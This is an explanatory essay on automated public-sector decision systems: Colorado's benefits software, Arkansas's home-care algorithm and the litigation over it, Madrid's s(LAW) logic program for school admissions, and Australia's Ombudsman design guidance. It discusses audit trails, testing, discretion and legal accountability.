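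Citron puts much of the blame on automation bias, which in her view leaves little difference between a system that decides alone and one whose results a caseworker must approve. Her evidence comes mostly from general research on how people use automated systems. Automation bias doesn't explain the workarounds well, because staff who enter false data to avoid a result plainly don't trust that result. It probably mattered more for less visible errors. For example, CBMS also failed to count phone bills as an expense, which could leave a household with too little in food stamps without making the amount look odd.

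Claimants had even less chance of finding the cause of an error, because CBMS kept no audit trail. Citron illustrates this with a sixty-year-old woman who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Under federal law, people staying temporarily in someone else's home count as homeless for up to ninety days, and homeless people can get more in food stamps. The caseworker picks the woman's living situation from a list and answers whether she is a "beggar", a question that no federal or state policy required. CBMS then classifies her as not homeless.

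The caseworker may have misunderstood the woman's stay with her sister, a programmer may have written a rule that excludes anyone who has stayed with relatives, or the answer to the "beggar" question may have decided the result. Each cause needs a different remedy, but neither the woman nor an appeal officer can tell which one applies. The state could not easily look for other people in her position because CBMS could not list the people it had found ineligible.

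### Arkansas: from 286 answers to a number of hours

The disputed rules in Arkansas came from statistics instead of a statute. Medicaid recipients there who have physical disabilities can choose state-funded care at home over a nursing home. Calo and Citron's *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes how nurses used to interview each person and then set the hours of care, up to 56 a week. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, to set the hours instead.

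A nurse still visited every year and asked 286 questions, on subjects from mental health to how much help the person needed with eating. The algorithm used the answers to sort people into levels of need, each with a standard number of hours of care, according to a 2021 Guardian article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Once the algorithm had placed someone in a level, nobody could move them to another, even if their needs changed.

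The levels came from interRAI, a non-profit coalition that licenses the algorithm to agencies in many states. Its president, Brant Fries, testified that statistical software had searched thousands of possibilities to find what best explained why one person's care costs more than another's. This produced a fixed set of rules that filled 17 pages in a simple programming language. A programmer then had to translate the rules into the software of the department's vendor.

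Some of the errors arose in that translation. The Markup (2020) reports that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the care hours of hundreds of people. Bradley Ledgerwood had cerebral palsy, and his parents cared for him at home. The new system cut his paid care from 56 hours a week to 32, although his condition had not changed. His family reluctantly began to consider a nursing home, according to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020).

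The levels themselves left out important facts, so correcting the vendor's mistakes would not have been enough. Calo and Citron list examples from the claimants' lawyers. The system gave no weight to whether people could walk, how often they fell or whether they had a history of incontinence. It treated a man whose foot had been amputated as having "no foot problems" and reduced his care. Someone with quadriplegia, dementia and schizophrenia received the same hours as someone with quadriplegia alone, although the department's own regulations required it to consider severity. The Guardian reports that one extra point, for instance for a fever in the previous three days, could change the outcome greatly.

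### What the lawsuits revealed

In 2016, severely disabled people began calling Legal Aid of Arkansas, a non-profit law firm, in large numbers. Its attorney Kevin De Liban sued the department in federal court that year on behalf of Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease. The lawsuit let the lawyers question under oath the people responsible for the system, which no claimant could have done alone. Department officials admitted that they did not know how the algorithm worked. They and their partners also admitted that they had missed the errors the claimants found and, in many instances, lacked the expertise to detect them.

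A second lawsuit, in state court, challenged the rule by which the department had adopted the system. The trial court temporarily barred the department from reducing the claimants' hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld this order in November 2017. The claimants alleged an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The court accepted that they faced irreparable harm and were likely to win. It also held that they did not have to go through the department's own appeals first, which mattered because an appeal about one person's hours would have been a poor way to examine 17 pages of code.

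The claimants eventually won in both courts. Their lawyer's account, *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, says about 4,000 of the 8,000 people in the scheme had faced cuts. A court struck down the algorithm, and the state legislature told the department to stop using it for home care.

Again, the people closest to the errors could not correct them. Ledgerwood's family knew that his needs had not changed since the year before, and a nurse who had just visited a man with one foot would almost certainly have noticed that the other was missing. But the nurse controlled only the answers, and the resulting level fixed the hours of care. Australia later gave its home care assessors a similarly limited role. The vendor could have corrected its translation, but it did not visit patients. The department could have changed or dropped the whole system, but its officials did not understand it well enough to know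 that they should.

### The case for consistency

In *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018), a report for the news site The Verge, Colin Lecher writes that nurses had previously had wide leeway to give the hours they thought necessary. The state took the decision away from them because it thought this leeway invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Craig Cloud, an administrator at the department, told a local television station that RUGs used "objective standards" and produced "consistent decisions".

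This is a serious argument, because two people with the same needs should get the same help, whether or not their nurse likes them. Personal judgement can go badly wrong, as it did when the Dutch officers gave a student a smaller grant because she could sew. Citron herself accepts that rules make similar treatment more likely and keep officials from rewarding people they find appealing.

But the algorithm was consistent only in giving the same hours to everyone at the same level. If people at one level have very different needs, identical hours are unfair to those who need more. Because a recent fever could affect the result, a person's care for the next year might also depend on the week of the nurse's visit, which brought back some of the arbitrariness that the state wanted to remove.

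The department could have tested its complaint about the nurses by having two nurses assess the same people separately and comparing the hours they set. If the hours differed a lot, it might have used the algorithm to suggest a number and let nurses depart from it if they gave written reasons. Supervisors could then have checked whether some nurses were always generous to certain clients.

The department hoped the algorithm would save money, and experts quoted by The Guardian say the underlying problem is a lack of public funding for home care. Nurses working with a smaller budget would also have had to cut hours. But Calo and Citron argue that an agency that wants to reduce care for certain people should announce this as a policy, so that the public can object, rather than hide it in a computer program.

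### Citron's remedies

In American law, due process requires the government to give people notice and a fair hearing before it takes away something important, such as Medicaid. An agency making a general rule must usually publish a proposal and respond to public comments. Citron's main argument is that systems like CBMS bypass both safeguards. A programmer who misreads a statute in effect makes a new rule for everyone, but nobody has proposed it publicly, and a claimant can't see it at a hearing.

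Citron argues that programs suit decisions where treating everyone alike matters more than adapting to the individual. Agencies should not automate a decision if the law says that an official "may" do something, or lets people plead circumstances that a programmer can't foresee. She takes seriously the objection that this merely replaces programmers' errors with officials' prejudices, because prejudice tends to harm the same group every time, whereas coding errors hurt some people and help others. She would therefore have the screen list the relevant factors, and would require officials to record their reasons and the weight they gave to each factor.

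Her second remedy is an audit trail for every decision, which should also name whoever entered or assessed the information. In the example of the homeless woman, it would immediately show which rule or answer had caused the refusal. It would have helped less in Arkansas, where a printout might have shown the words "no foot problems" but not how many hours of care a man with one foot needs.

Agencies should also train the officials who hear appeals to recognise automation bias, and require them to explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. Citron cites studies in which people with such training checked a system's suggestions more carefully. But even a well-trained official can only help people who appeal. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, the Yale scholar Jerry Mashaw made this kind of criticism in the 1970s. He argued that fair hearings would never be enough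 to make decisions accurate, and that agencies needed routine quality checks.

Testing comes closest to such a check. Citron wants independent policy experts to write hypothetical cases, including unusual ones, with the correct outcomes. The agency would run these cases through the system before launch, during rollout and whenever policy changes. It could refuse to accept a vendor's system until it passed. She also suggests it may be worth keeping the cases secret so that vendors can't prepare their software for the test.

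A single test case about a pregnant woman would probably have exposed one of the worst rules in Colorado's benefits system. Testing is harder where the law does not give the right answer. No statute sets the hours of care for a person with quadriplegia and dementia, so testers would have to ask experienced nurses, and Arkansas had just decided not to trust nurses' judgement. Still, a tester who included people with cerebral palsy, diabetes and amputations would have found results that no nurse could defend.

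Citron's most controversial proposal is that vendors should publish their source code. Texas had refused to release the design of its benefits system because it said this would reveal confidential information about clients. Citron finds that unconvincing, because the rules contain no personal data. The need to protect trade secrets is a stronger objection, but not in Colorado, where public employees wrote the decision tables. When she asked Colorado for the tables and the programmers' notes, she received only the lists of corrections.

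Publishing the code might also force agencies into a slow public procedure each time someone found that it differed from the law. Citron replies that a plain mistake only needs correcting, but that a programmer's addition to policy, such as the "beggar" question, deserves public comment. Since few people can read code, she also proposes review boards on which benefit recipients and other members of the public could comment on a system's design and testing.

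### Who pays for the expert

To prove that a rule is wrong, a claimant may need an expert to analyse the program, which is expensive. Courts decide whether the state must allow such a safeguard by weighing the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the cost to the government, a test from the 1976 case *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Citron argues that this test gives the wrong answer for software if a court looks at only one case.

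Suppose the expert costs $50,000, far more than the $4,000 in benefits that one claimant stands to lose. If the same wrong rule affects 1,000 people, a single correction protects $4 million at a cost of $50 per person. The cost of an ordinary hearing can't be shared this way, because each case needs its own. In *Goss v. Lopez*, a case about nine suspended students, the Supreme Court refused to require full hearings because schools would have had to pay for a new one at every future suspension.

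The calculation depends on the expert finding something. A court can't know beforehand whether a claimant has discovered a rule that harms thousands or has simply been turned down fairly, and paying for ten examinations that found nothing would change the result. Citron's argument is therefore strongest where there are already signs of a common fault, such as many similar complaints or a sudden drop in care for people whose health is stable.

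Later proposals build on hers. In *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) want agencies to try a system on real cases before introducing it, and to make sure that nobody in the trial ends up worse off than under the old system. Agencies should keep old versions of the software so that they can reproduce a disputed decision. They should also treat a high rate of challenges as a possible sign of a flaw, and plan from the start how to abandon the system. If the law provides care on the basis of medical necessity, claimants must be able to present evidence that the program ignores. The man with the amputated foot could then have used such evidence to challenge the algorithm's result, even if nobody had corrected the algorithm.

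Calo and Citron argue that legislatures give agencies wide powers largely because agencies have expertise and can adapt to circumstances. In their view, an agency that buys a system it can't explain, and then doesn't let its nurses depart from the result, has weakened the case for those powers. They do not oppose automation as such, but they think agencies should adopt tools that add to their expertise.

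### Both systems since

Colorado still uses CBMS. In 2020 the Colorado Center on Law and Policy, an anti-poverty organisation, traced errors to the system, including out-of-date financial information and wrong deadlines for clients' replies. Deloitte, which had reviewed the system in 2005, has maintained it since 2018. The centre's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025) puts the state's spending on Deloitte at $30–50 million a year, and at least $315 million in total by the end of the 2025 fiscal year. According to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality, a county worker could have to go through 80 screens to process one moderately complex application, copying some data by hand from one screen to another.

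These later reports are more about old data, delays and awkward screens than misread statutes, so they do not show whether the rules now match the law. Their criticism is partly about workload. A caseworker who has to get through 80 screens has little time to check whether the system's answer makes sense.

Arkansas dropped RUGs for home care, but disputes over cuts continued. In 2023 the department agreed to pay $460,000 to settle another lawsuit, in which three disabled people said it had wrongly reduced or ended their care. It also promised changes to prevent improper cuts in the scheme, which by then served about 11,000 people (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case*, 2023).

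The Arkansas rulings did not bind other states. Calo and Citron wrote in 2020 that New York was still using the algorithm, and that Idaho had faced a lawsuit over its own tool, which cut people's hours without a meaningful explanation. In *Calculated Need*, a comparison of five states' algorithms, Osman, Paul and Weil explain that Medicaid home care is a federal scheme, but each state designs its own rules and systems for deciding who is eligible. Lawyers who find a fault in one state may therefore have to prove it again in another.

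## School admissions in Madrid: a program that marks where the law leaves a choice

Programmers in Colorado settled legal questions inside the code, where caseworkers could not see that anyone had made a choice. Computer scientists and lawyers at Rey Juan Carlos University in Madrid have tried to avoid this with s(LAW), a framework for encoding legislation (Arias, Moreno-Rebato et al., 2023). They designed it to report more than one lawful outcome for the same case, with the assumption behind each, and applied it to the rules for admitting pupils to publicly funded secondary schools in the Madrid region.

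### Where the admission rules leave room

Families in the region may choose a school. If a school has more applicants than places, it ranks the applicants by points. Applicants get points for having a sibling at the school, for living nearby or having a parent who works nearby, and for a family income low enough to qualify for certain benefits. Large and single-parent families, pupils with a disability, and several other groups also get points. Each school can award a few more points for circumstances it chooses. Drawing lots settles any remaining ties.

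Most of this procedure is what Spanish lawyers call regulated, meaning that the authority must apply the rule once the facts are established. Applying the rule can still be difficult. For example, a council handling a planning application may have to interpret a great deal of planning law, but if the project complies, the council can't refuse it for political reasons.

A school that decides what to reward with its own points is exercising discretion. "Force majeure" requires interpretation instead, because the authority may assign pupils to a school outside their district in such an emergency, but the rules don't list the events that count. The EU's Court of Justice defines force majeure as abnormal and unforeseeable circumstances that a party could not control and could not have avoided even with all due care. A flood that closes a school would probably qualify. In other cases, the law is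 clear but the family has not handed in a document.

Spanish judges can review whether an authority applied the term "force majeure" correctly and whether a family lived near the school, but not why a school chose one of several lawful options. Arias and colleagues say that most Spanish legal scholars also reject fully automated decisions where the authority has discretion. Their program therefore works out the regulated part and sets out the options for the rest.

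### Facts, rules, queries and "not"

In logic programming, the programmer writes down what is true, and the inference engine searches for what follows. A program consists of facts and rules. The fact `large_family(lucia).` means that Lucía belongs to a large family. A rule has its conclusion on the left and its conditions on the right:

```
place(X) :- common(X), specific(X).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and X stands for any applicant. This rule gives an applicant a place if she meets a common requirement and a specific one. When two rules have the same conclusion, either is enough to establish it. A query is a question such as `?- place(lucia).`, which the engine answers by working backwards from the conclusion to the facts.

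The word "not" needs more care. Negation as failure, which the 1986 program for the British Nationality Act used, treats `not same_district(lucia)` as true whenever the engine can't prove that Lucía lives in the district. This works well for exceptions, because a general rule can apply unless the engine finds one. The Madrid rules have such an exception for pupils who want to move from a non-bilingual public school to a bilingual section. They need a certificate of English, at level B1 for the first two years and the higher level B2 for the next two.

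s(LAW) also has a stronger "not", written as a minus sign, for evidence that something is false. With it, an official can record that Lucía's family is definitely not large, as opposed to merely having no certificate on file. If there is no evidence either way, the builders can have the program consider both possibilities.

### Two rules that block each other

To leave force majeure open, Arias and colleagues use a pair of rules, shown here with slightly simpler names:

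```
force_majeure    :- not no_force_majeure.
no_force_majeure :- not force_majeure.
```

Each conclusion holds if the other fails, so an engine for Prolog, the language of the 1986 program, would alternate between the two rules forever. s(LAW) instead uses answer set programming, which goes back to a 1988 paper by Gelfond and Lifschitz. This method looks for sets of conclusions that are consistent with the rules. A set passes if assuming it is correct and applying the rules produces exactly the same set.

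| Assume that these hold | The rules then produce | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Neither | No |
| Neither | Both | No |
| Only force majeure | Only force majeure | Yes |
| Only no force majeure | Only no force majeure | Yes |

The two sets that pass are called models. The program has no rule for choosing between them, so a person has to choose.

Most answer set systems begin by writing out every rule for every possible value of its variables. With a large database, this can produce explanations that are too long to use. s(CASP), the inference engine that s(LAW) uses, instead starts from the query and follows only the rules it needs. It returns the relevant part of a model and the steps behind it. When it reaches the circle above, it assumes force majeure and records the assumption.

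### One applicant, two outcomes

Here is a simplified version of the Madrid code, to which the two force majeure rules also belong:

```
place(X)    :- common(X), specific(X).
common(X)   :- large_family(X).
specific(X) :- sibling_at_school(X).
specific(X) :- near(X).
near(X)     :- same_district(X).
near(X)     :- not same_district(X), force_majeure.
large_family(lucia).
```

Lucía, an invented applicant, has no sibling at the school and lives in another district. An official asks whether she may have a place. The engine finds that she meets the common requirement, because her family is large. It then looks for a specific requirement. The rule about siblings fails, and so does the first rule about living near the school. The second rule works for someone from another district, but only in a case of force majeure. The engine reaches the circular pair and assumes that force majeure holds.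 In the style of s(LAW), the official would read something like this:

```
Lucía may have a place, because
  she meets a common requirement, because
    she belongs to a large family, and
  she meets a specific requirement, because
    the school counts as near, because
      she lives in another district, and
      it is assumed that force majeure holds.
```

The program builds these sentences from templates that its programmers attach to the conditions in the code. The official can see from the last line what to find out. The assumption may be justified if a flood has closed the school in Lucía's own district, but not if nothing unusual has happened.

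To see the other outcome, the official has to ask separately whether Lucía may be left without a place. The program again returns yes, this time with the explanation that she has no sibling at the school, that she lives in another district, and that force majeure is assumed not to apply.

An official who asks only the first question will not see the refusal, because a query about getting a place returns only models in which the applicant gets one. A busy official might also read "may have a place" and miss the assumption six lines below. An interface for everyday use should probably run both queries and show the answers side by side.

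The rules for force majeure don't include X, because whether a flood counts doesn't depend on the applicant. But the program doesn't carry assumptions from one query to the next, so one official could accept the assumption for Lucía on Monday and another could reject it for her neighbour on Tuesday. To prevent this, the authority would have to decide once whether the flood counts and enter the answer as a fact.

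### The school's own criterion

Arias and colleagues use the same pattern for discretion. In their code, a criterion a school has added counts for an applicant if the applicant fits it, it serves the purpose of the law, it is not unlawful, and the school chooses to apply it. The first three conditions set the legal limits of the school's choice. The code represents the choice itself as a pair of rules that block each other, so the school applies the criterion in one model and doesn't in the other.

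In a test of two criteria, the program accepted one that favours foreign pupils and rejected one that favours pupils of a particular ethnic group. The explanation it gave for the rejection was that the criterion promotes diversity but is illegal because it discriminates by race.

The programmers supplied the important part of what looks like legal reasoning here. They wrote a line of code classifying the ethnic criterion as discrimination by race, and wrote no similar line for the criterion for foreign pupils. Someone with legal knowledge had to decide beforehand how to treat each criterion.

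The program would also treat a new criterion as lawful if nobody had entered a fact against it. If a school wanted to reward children who sing in a church choir, and an administrator entered that this promotes diversity, the program would offer it as a lawful option unless someone also entered that it discriminates by religion. Arias and colleagues say that schools may not award points for a high IQ either, but the code lists only discrimination by sex, race and religion as unlawful. The program would reject an IQ criterion only because nobody has entered that it promotes diversity.

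### Six test students

The published test consists of six students, all from non-bilingual schools and all applying to the second year of a bilingual section.

| Student | Main facts | Result of the first query | What the result assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large family, sibling at the school, English certificate | Place | Nothing |
| 2 | Large family, sibling at the school, no English certificate | No place | Nothing |
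| 3 | Large family, English certificate, no sibling, other district | Place | Force majeure |
| 4 | Sibling at the school, benefit and English certificate unknown | Place | The student has both |
| 5 | Foreign pupil who meets no ordinary requirement | Place | The school applies its criterion |
| 6 | Member of the ethnic group who meets no ordinary requirement | No place | Nothing |

All six results follow from the rules, and the program can explain refusals as well as approvals. It traces student 2's refusal to the missing B1 certificate. An official can also rule out an assumption in the query itself. For example, student 3 no longer gets a place if the official excludes force majeure.

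Student 4 is perhaps the most useful example for everyday work. Two facts are unknown, which makes four combinations, and the student gets a place in only one of them. The explanation that Arias and colleagues print for a refusal mentions only the missing benefit. A family that then brought proof of the benefit might be surprised to learn that the English certificate was also missing. The program can help, because an official can collect the different models and compare their assumptions. But the number of combinations doubles with each unknown, so ten independent unknowns would give 1,024. s(CASP) limits the number by ignoring whatever the query doesn't depend on.

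The assumptions for students 3, 4 and 5 call for different responses. For student 3, an authority must judge whether an event was force majeure, and a court can correct that judgement. Student 4's family has to bring two documents. Student 5's school may choose. But the printed justifications describe all three as something that "is assumed". An official who treated force majeure as a free choice would make a legal mistake. Different wording for each would help, and it should not be hard to add because the builders already mark discretion and ambiguity separately in the code.

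The abstract mentions a benchmark, but the author manuscript gives no running times, although it lists the laptop and software version used. Arias and colleagues argue that s(CASP) can handle larger problems than systems that write out every rule in advance, but an example with six students and a few dozen rules is a weak test of that claim.

The code is also much simpler than the real procedure. It leaves out the points for each criterion and the limit on the number of places, so an official can use it to check whether two students both qualify, but not to decide which of them should get the last seat. Arias and colleagues planned to add the points next.

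### What changed since 1986

s(LAW) belongs to the tradition of the British Nationality Act program. Sergot and colleagues never intended theirs to become a working system either. By December 1983, they had about 150 of its roughly 500 rules running on a small computer, and they tested it on a limited number of real and imaginary people. In January 1984 they showed it to Home Office officials who had helped draft the act. The officials saw a use for it that had little to do with deciding cases: the same technique could help people draft rules and try them out before they came into force.

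The older program also left some questions open in its answers. It answered, for example, that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Administrative Discretion Using Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming*, write that to their knowledge s(LAW) is the only system that can model vague concepts. That claim seems too strong, given the older program's answer about Peter. Unlike the older program, s(LAW) also gives the opposite outcome, with its own explanation, and checks that a discretionary choice stays within the law.

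The second "not" in s(LAW) also solves a problem in the older program. If the parents of an abandoned newborn are unknown, the program can't prove that either was British or settled in the country. Under negation as failure, it would conclude that neither was and refuse the baby citizenship, which is the opposite of what the act is meant to do. Sergot and colleagues avoided this by having the program ask the user whether a known parent had failed to qualify. In s(LAW), a programmer can write that condition with the minus sign, so that it holds only if there is evidence that the parents didn't qualify.

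Arias and colleagues write that either lawmakers can rewrite the law to suit computers, or programmers can use languages that handle vague law. As an example of the first strategy, they mention a Singapore rule on lawyers' professional conduct, whose translation changed the word "business". They chose the second strategy, which leaves the law's wording alone.

### Writing a rule already interprets it

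Philip Leith, of the law school at Queen's University Belfast, attacked the whole approach in a 1986 article on "fundamental errors" in legal logic programming. Robert Kowalski, the leading figure in the Nationality Act group, replied in *The Guardian* the following year. Leith (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, restates the objection that people constantly reinterpret a statute in the light of new facts and opposing arguments, whereas a coded rule fixes one reading. He finds it absurd to imagine two parties in court, each waving a printout in their own favour.

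Part of his evidence comes from interviews with barristers. One said that almost every case depended on the judge. Another, who worked on licensing law, said that the courts had defined every word of the statute and that clients would pay to argue the smallest point. Someone who translated that statute from its text alone would miss most of what the lawyers knew. The Nationality Act did not pose this problem in 1983 because it was too new for there to be any court decisions on it, which was one reason the group chose it.

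Sergot and colleagues had a narrower aim than Leith's criticism suggests. They wrote that they were trying only to apply rules mechanically to individual cases, not to simulate legal reasoning. They also admitted that nobody can rigorously prove that a translation of a statute is correct. In a more recent reply, a dissertation at the University of Alberta, Morris (2020) argues that most of the criticisms lose their force if people treat the code as one interpretation of the law and not as its correct meaning.

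That reply works fairly well for school admissions. The example of the two printouts comes from a courtroom, where lawyers are paid to argue opposing sides. An admissions office has to read the rules the same way for thousands of applications, so it would have an official interpretation in a manual even without a computer. But a family can only argue against that interpretation if they know it is an interpretation. The office would have to publish it, name whoever approved it, and listen when a parent proposes a better one.

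s(LAW) goes a step further by keeping two readings available, but only where the builders noticed that there were two. The Madrid code contains at least one choice that it doesn't mark. By Arias and colleagues' own account, a school's criterion is worth a small number of points. In the code, it is enough for a place by itself, even for a pupil who meets none of the ordinary requirements. It also lets in a pupil without the required English certificate, as happened with student 5. Whether a school may waive the English requirement is a legal question, and the printed justification gives no sign that the programmers answered it.

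They may have meant this only as a simplification for the example. Still, it supports Leith's point better than any courtroom scene, because two of the authors are lawyers and the project was meant to keep choices visible. An outside reviewer who compared the rules with the statute would have a reasonable chance of spotting it.

### Would officials decide better?

Nobody has shown that these justifications improve decisions, and Arias and colleagues report no trial with officials, parents or judges. They expect the templates to help legal experts who can't program, which is plausible for a short approval like Lucía's. The refusal of student 2 is harder to follow. It is 19 lines long, and some lines refer to a criterion, "Var0", that isn't one of the two the school had added. An official would have to read past those lines to be sure that the missing certificate was the real reason.

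A simple trial could test whether the justifications help officials catch errors. All the officials would decide the same applications, but half would see the full justification and half only the result. Some results would rest on an assumption that the file contradicts. If the officials who saw the justifications caught no more of these than the others did, the extra text would have done little good.

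Detailed reasons also raise a privacy problem because they can mention a parent's disability, a family's benefits or violence a mother has suffered. For schools in Ceuta and Melilla, two Spanish cities in North Africa, the education ministry allows publication of total scores only and reserves the breakdown for internal use and the people concerned. As part of a wider search for admissions data, Moreno Rebato and Rodríguez García, who also worked on s(LAW), checked the schools' websites and found that one school had published the full breakdown, including information about gender violence (*El acceso a los datos en los procesos de asignación de plazas*, 2025).

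They wanted the data to compare ways of allocating school places, such as zoning, a lottery or a single district for the whole city. Their project uses s(LAW) to study which method best fits the value of equity and avoids segregation between schools. This is closer to what the Home Office officials had in mind in 1984 than to helping someone decide Lucía's application.

The authorities at first refused to release the data, so the two researchers complained to the transparency bodies. The Madrid region had said the request would take too much reworking, but after it lost the complaint, it quickly supplied all 368,721 applications from one admissions round. The file shows the points for each criterion, the final score and whether a lottery decided the place. Barcelona released less detail. It grouped the points together and removed school names, because Catalan law restricts information that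 could encourage segregation.

Madrid's schools handle admissions through a different system, Raíces, which all publicly funded schools must use. The released file would allow a much better test of s(LAW) than the six students did. Once s(LAW) includes the points, its developers could recalculate a whole year's scores and check every difference from the official ones. Some differences would come from mistakes in their code, and others might come from mistakes in the real decisions.

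*Judicial Discretion as Normative Reasoning* (Dik and Markovich, 2025) also uses answer set programming, in this case to model judges' discretion. *Explaining Discretionary Judicial Decisions Using Answer Set Programming* (Dik, 2025) starts from a finished decision in a child custody case. It encodes the facts and the judge's stated evaluation, then works out how much weight each factor must have carried. It also identifies reasoning that can't support the outcome and finds other weights that would support it. The same method could check a school board's discretionary decision if the board wrote down its reasons as well as the result.

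## Australia's design rules for systems that assist decision-makers

The builders of the Madrid program marked legal choices in its code but reported no trial with officials. Australia's federal government, by contrast, has since 2004 published advice for agencies that already run systems to assist decision-makers. The advice covers what officials should see on the screen, what the program should record, and how staff should write and test the rules.

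### From 27 principles to the 2025 guide

The advice began with the Administrative Review Council, which reported to the federal Attorney-General on administrative law. The council published an issues paper, *Automated assistance in administrative decision-making* (2003), and then its Report No. 46 in November 2004. By then, most federal departments used some kind of rule-based software, according to CIO's *Government review finds humans better experts than software*. The tax office and Centrelink, which pays benefits, were among the heaviest users. The council found the software useful but wanted people to stay in control of decisions and responsible for them. It set out 27 principles of best practice.

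A working group from several agencies turned these principles into a practical guide in February 2007. The checklist for that guide, summarised in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Assistance in Administrative Decision-Making* (2007), already had headings for modelling the rules, verifying them with outsiders and auditing decisions. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, updated the guide in 2019 with the privacy regulator and the Attorney-General's Department. The same three bodies produced the current edition, the Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), in March 2025.

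Much of the wording is unchanged from the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2019 edition, *Automated Decision-making*, but several pieces of advice are now firmer.

| Subject | 2019 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Automating a discretion | Consult experts in administrative law, and outside lawyers where necessary | Avoid it until independent outside lawyers have advised |
| Source of the rules | Follow the structure of the law or the policy | Follow the law, and check any policy against it |
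| Explaining a decision | A printout of the result may not be enough | A printout of the result is not enough |
| Errors that affect many people | No section on the subject | Plan how to find and correct them before the system starts |
| Telling the public | Publish information about the system | Also tell people when a system makes decisions that materially affect their rights |

Some of these changes look like responses to Robodebt. From 2016 to 2019, this scheme calculated welfare debts for more than 400,000 people, often without reliable evidence (Chaney, 2026, *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*). In 2023, a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong investigative powers, found that the scheme had been illegal.

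The 2025 edition also dropped the 2019 checklist question about whether the system clearly identified every point that needed human input because it involved discretion or judgement, and replaced it with one about outside legal advice. A project manager who works only from the checklist is now more likely to consult a lawyer, but may be less likely to check whether the system shows caseworkers where their judgement is needed.

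### What the official sees

A judgement question can look like any other field on a screen. If "Date of birth" and "Shares a household?" both have a box beside them, a tired caseworker may treat the second as another fact to copy from the register. The Commonwealth Ombudsman therefore wants the system to state expressly when the final decision is a matter for the official's judgement. In Maria's case, the household question might come with the line "The answer is not in the register. Please decide on the evidence."

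The 2019 advice was to attach this message to the question, not to the final decision. The older wording suits an expert system better. Maria's caseworker has no choice to make at the end, because the result follows automatically from the answer to an earlier question.

The system should also prompt officials for judgement only where it is relevant. If Maria lives alone, the household question should not appear. This saves time and keeps officials from weighing factors the law doesn't allow. But if the register has missed Jonas, the question will not appear either, and the caseworker may never think of it.

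Once the system displays the question, it can list the factors that matter, with links to the law, policy and court decisions. For a shared household, these might be who cooks for whom, how the two people divide the rent, and whether they have a joint bank account. A new caseworker who would have looked only at the bedrooms now also asks about the bank account. Citron proposed similar screens for American agencies.

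A list can also narrow the decision. In law, an official fetters a discretion by tying it in advance to a fixed rule, and the Ombudsman asks agencies to check that their rules don't do this. Suppose Maria and Jonas eat together only because a burst pipe has put one of the two kitchens out of use. A list is unlikely to include that. A text field for other circumstances would help, as long as what the caseworker writes there can change the answer.

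The system should then require officials to record their reasons, preferably in the system itself. These reasons can go into the letter to the applicant, which should normally give:

- the decision
- the important facts and how the official weighed the evidence
- why the official preferred this decision to the alternatives
- the legal power behind it
- ways to challenge it

Officials may edit the letter to make it clearer, which might have prevented some of the baffling letters that Groothuis found in the Dutch housing system. The weakness of a compulsory box for reasons is that an official with forty files to finish may paste the same sentence into all of them.

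Access to the system should also match legal authority. Suppose the town has paid Maria too much, and its law allows only team leaders to waive repayment. Her caseworker would see the waiver option greyed out, with a button to send the file to a team leader. Managers should be able to check every decision against the list of delegates and find any made without authority. The Ombudsman considers this especially important where staff hold powers under several acts, or work for another agency or a contractor.

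Access rights only determine who can use the functions that the software contains. If the builders leave out a choice that the law gives officials, as happened with Australian unemployment benefits, changing access rights will not let anyone make that choice in the software.

### A record that a reviewer can use

The Ombudsman recommends that the system generate an audit trail automatically, from the rules and the facts of the case. For Maria, with invented section numbers, it might look like this:

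```
2 May 10:04  Register: one other adult at the address (Jonas)
2 May 10:04  Rule 4, section 8(2): do the two share a household?
2 May 10:31  Answer: no (L. Bakker, delegate under section 3)
             Reason: locked bedrooms, separate food
2 May 10:31  Rule 3, section 8(1): limit 1,400, income 900
2 May 10:32  Result: pay 500 a month (decided by L. Bakker)
```

An appeal officer can quickly see that the whole result depends on one answer. The recorded reason doesn't mention the car that Maria and Jonas bought together, so the officer can ask whether the caseworker knew about it. The homeless woman in Colorado had no such record to rely on.

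Users must not be able to alter the audit trail. It should show who created or changed an entry and when, and, for private matters, who viewed it. It should also record changes to the program and the law it is based on, because otherwise a reviewer may test an old decision against rules that did not exist when it was made.

The trail is also useful before the decision. A caseworker who reads it may notice that the program has counted a student loan as income. But none of these methods gives the caseworker the power to replace a wrong result.

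### Keeping the rules close to the law

The Ombudsman's first recommendation for the rules is to copy the structure of the legislation as well as its content. In Maria's town, rule 4 defines a partner and rule 5 makes an exception for parents and children. A programmer could merge the two into one efficient condition, but a lawyer would then have to take it apart to compare it with the act. If the rules stay separate, the lawyer can read them side by side with the act, in the same order.

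Copying the law this closely tends to expose problems. Staff may discover that two sections conflict, or that the agency has applied one of them inconsistently for years. The people in charge of the project should settle such problems openly rather than let a programmer choose the reading that is easiest to code. Since 2025, the guide has made consistency with the legislation the goal.

Each rule should also cite its source. Citations help staff find the rules that an amendment affects, as in the software that Fejes and Futó describe. Requiring them can also expose rules that have no source, such as Colorado's rule about pregnant women and approved facilities, for which staff would have found no section number to enter.

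A citation shows where a rule came from, but the rule may still be wrong. If someone types €1,040 instead of €1,400, the reference to section 8(1) is still correct. The 2025 edition adds a warning that policy manuals may not have kept up with the law. A rule that follows an outdated manual may therefore have a citation and still be unlawful.

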